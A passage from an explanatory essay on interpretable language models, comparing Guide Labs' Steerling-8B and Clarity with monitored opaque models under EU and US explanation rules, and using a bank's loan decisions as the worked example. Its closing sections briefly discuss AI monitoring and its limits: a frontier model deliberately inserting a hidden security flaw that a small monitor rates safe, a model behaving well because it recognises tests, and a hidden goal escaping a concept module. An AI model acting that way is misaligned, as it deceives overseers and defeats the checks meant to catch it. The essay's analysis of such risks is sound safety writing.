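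She also proposes a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Steerling-8B trails stronger models of its size on benchmarks, so the rule would rarely force a company to choose it. Her weaker proposal would suit language models better. It would require companies introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would also make them check whether the decision needs a language model at all.

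### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require anyone to explain a model's internal mechanisms. Its main requirements for explanation apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 sets out a system provider's obligations to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. They must also describe any ability to help explain an output, but only "where applicable", which allows for systems without that ability.

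According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer, without describing any neuron or layer, that the system recommended refusing the loan, that a loan officer reviewed the recommendation, and that the main elements were existing debt and irregular income.

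It is still unclear how much detail makes an explanation meaningful. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must learn enough to challenge a decision effectively. Rudin raised a similar doubt about whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required explanations to be faithful to the model. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc finds the right to explanation more explicit in the AI Act than in the GDPR, but Article 86 of the Act does not mention faithfulness either.

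The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 13. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. A system on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

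The right in Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, because the Act's general start date did not move, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). However, it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules were postponed. The right may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

Regulators can ask for more than customers can. Under the same regulation, the EU's AI Office can order the operators it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. The office can also appoint outside experts to help it. The regulation doesn't specify what kind of explanation the operators must provide.

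### What a US lender must tell an applicant

US credit law is stricter about whether an explanation is true. A lender that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An imitation model that identified the wrong factor would therefore fail this requirement, even if it predicted every decision correctly.

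The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is also unlikely to help the applicant. The rule therefore requires the lender to report faithfully what went into a decision, but not to explain the computation that followed.

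The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry on the circular (2022). The withdrawal removed the guidance on algorithms but not the underlying duty to give accurate reasons.

### What Clarity offers

Clarity, Guide Labs' product for organisations that want readable models, is a chatbot that runs on the instruction-trained version of Steerling-8B. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced it on 3 June as an invitation-only research preview. When a user selects a passage in an answer, a panel beside the answer lists the concepts that contributed to it and shows similar passages from the training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the two answers. In one demonstration,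 strengthening "Marine Sea Life" shifts an answer about African fauna to fish.

Clarity launched without input attribution, the feature most relevant to a credit refusal. Input attribution shows which parts of a prompt mattered most, and Plant and Guo list it among the features still to come. A lender has to name factors in the application, and a list of concepts such as "credit risk" would not do that.

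Their hiring example also shows less than they suggest. The model described a computer scientist as a man until they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", which made the description gender-neutral. They concluded that people could have more confidence in the chatbot's support for hiring, but a model can write neutrally and still rank women lower. A better test would compare its recommendations for pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's apparent gender.

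Plant and Guo present suppression as a way to align a product without retraining it. Even in the favourable test that Adebayo mentions, 29% of outputs remained harmful, so a company would still need other safeguards.

The announcement lists no customers, prices or response times, so it isn't evidence of adoption. Some of the hardware requirements can be estimated from the design. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre GPU. The concept module adds only about 3% to the arithmetic per token. Tracing outputs to training data needs more storage, because the search covers about 11 billion stored chunks. Even if each chunk took only 64 bytes, the index would be about 700 gigabytes, over 40 times the size of the model.

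Generating text by diffusion also changes the amount of computation and the number of sequential passes. If the model fills in four tokens of a 64-token block on each pass, it needs 16 passes over all 64 positions, or 1,024 position calculations. A next-token model would need 64 passes over one position each. The diffusion model does 16 times the arithmetic in a quarter as many passes, which could make it faster for one user but more expensive for a company serving many at once.

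### Monitoring an opaque model

An organisation can instead deploy a stronger opaque model and attach a monitor, such as a probe that reads its activations and flags signs of fraud or a dangerous request. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered information accurately even from networks with randomised embeddings. This is a serious objection to using probes as explanations, but a monitor only has to predict, so a probe that reliably flags fraud is useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

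It is hard to make a probe reliable when its target is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is correct. Staff, or a second check that uses more compute, would have to review the alarms. The logs would record which conversations triggered an alarm, but not why the model answered as it did.

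Another limitation is that a company using a model through its developer's online service usually can't see the activations. It has to rely on the developer's monitors or check only the input and output text. Companies can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model, such as Steerling-8B, themselves.

### A bank's choice

Suppose a bank wants a language model to read loan applications, including letters and account statements, and recommend approval or refusal. It could use an interpretable 8-billion-parameter model like Steerling-8B or a stronger opaque model with monitoring.

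With either model, the bank can look for the factors behind a refusal by changing the application and running the model again. If a longer period of residence turns a refusal into an approval, residence mattered. With the readable model, the bank can also blank out a passage, which is a fair test because the model trained on blanks. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance this way:

importance = score with the token − score with a blank in its place

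Changing one factor at a time can miss the reasons for a refusal with either model. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has high debt or has lived at their address for less than a year, and an applicant meets both conditions. Changing either factor alone doesn't reverse the refusal, so neither seems to matter. The bank would have to change both together to see their effect. Testing every combination takes 1,024 runs for 10 factors and over a million for 20. Integrated gradients, the method Steerling-8B's developers use for input attribution, would attribute the refusal to both factors, but it relies on mixtures of words and blanks that the model never saw in training.

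| What the bank wants to document | Readable 8B model | Stronger opaque model with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that affected the recommendation | Yes, by changing or blanking parts of the application | Yes, by changing parts of the application |
| Concepts behind the final score | Yes, exactly, though their names may be incomplete | Only signs of concepts the monitor looks for, not their effect on the score |
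| How the layers reached those concepts | No | No, or only partly if the bank can run circuit tracing |
| Accuracy and fairness on the bank's own cases | Yes, by testing | Yes, by testing |
| Sources in the training data | Similar passages, which may not have influenced the output | Usually none |

For a refusal notice, the first row matters most, and the readable model has only a modest advantage there. Its concept list is more useful for investigating mistakes. For example, if the list showed that a concept for a particular religion contributed to refusals, the bank would have a reason to investigate. A monitor would miss this unless someone had thought to look for it. The bank has to weigh this benefit against any extra errors from the weaker model. It can't estimate those from general benchmarks, so it would need to test both models on its own past applications.

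Rudin's argument suggests a better choice than either. The bank could use a language model only to extract facts from the documents, such as income, debt and length of residence, and pass them to a short scoring table that makes the recommendation. Staff can check each extracted fact against its source, and the table gives the exact reasons for a refusal. The language model can then be opaque, so the bank can pick whichever one extracts facts most accurately. This works only if a few facts are enough for a good decision. It would not work for tasks such as judging a legal argument, where much of the relevant information is in the text itself.

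### Why a readable 8B model is not enough for frontier safety

A frontier developer can't divide up the problem this way, because it wants to use the abilities of the same model it is worried about. Correct outputs are not enough to show that such a model works as its developers assume. Adebayo describes a transformer trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that gives almost perfect directions. When researchers reconstructed a map from the model, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. If a model can do its usual task well with such a distorted map, its performance on that task is a poor guide to what it will do when conditions change.

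A readable 8-billion-parameter model wouldn't reveal what a frontier model has learned, because models can reach the same answer by different methods, as the three ways of adding numbers show. The smaller model may also lack the behaviour that causes concern. Anthropic's researchers had to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's own activations to find out whether it behaved well partly because it recognised tests. They couldn't have studied this in a small model that can't recognise a test.

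The developer could use the small model as a monitor that reads the larger model's output, but the explanations would then be about the monitor. Suppose the frontier model writes a program with a well-hidden security flaw, and the small model rates the program as safe. The concept list might correctly show that "software engineering" raised the score of "safe". That would explain the small model's mistake, but the developer still wouldn't know why the larger model wrote the flaw or whether it did so deliberately.

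Small readable models could help more directly if researchers found ways to connect them to large ones. Gao and colleagues tried to do this with bridges, but the bridges have so far worked for only two tasks in four-layer models. The other option is to make the frontier model itself readable, but a concept module would leave the layers before it unexplained, and a hidden goal could operate there.
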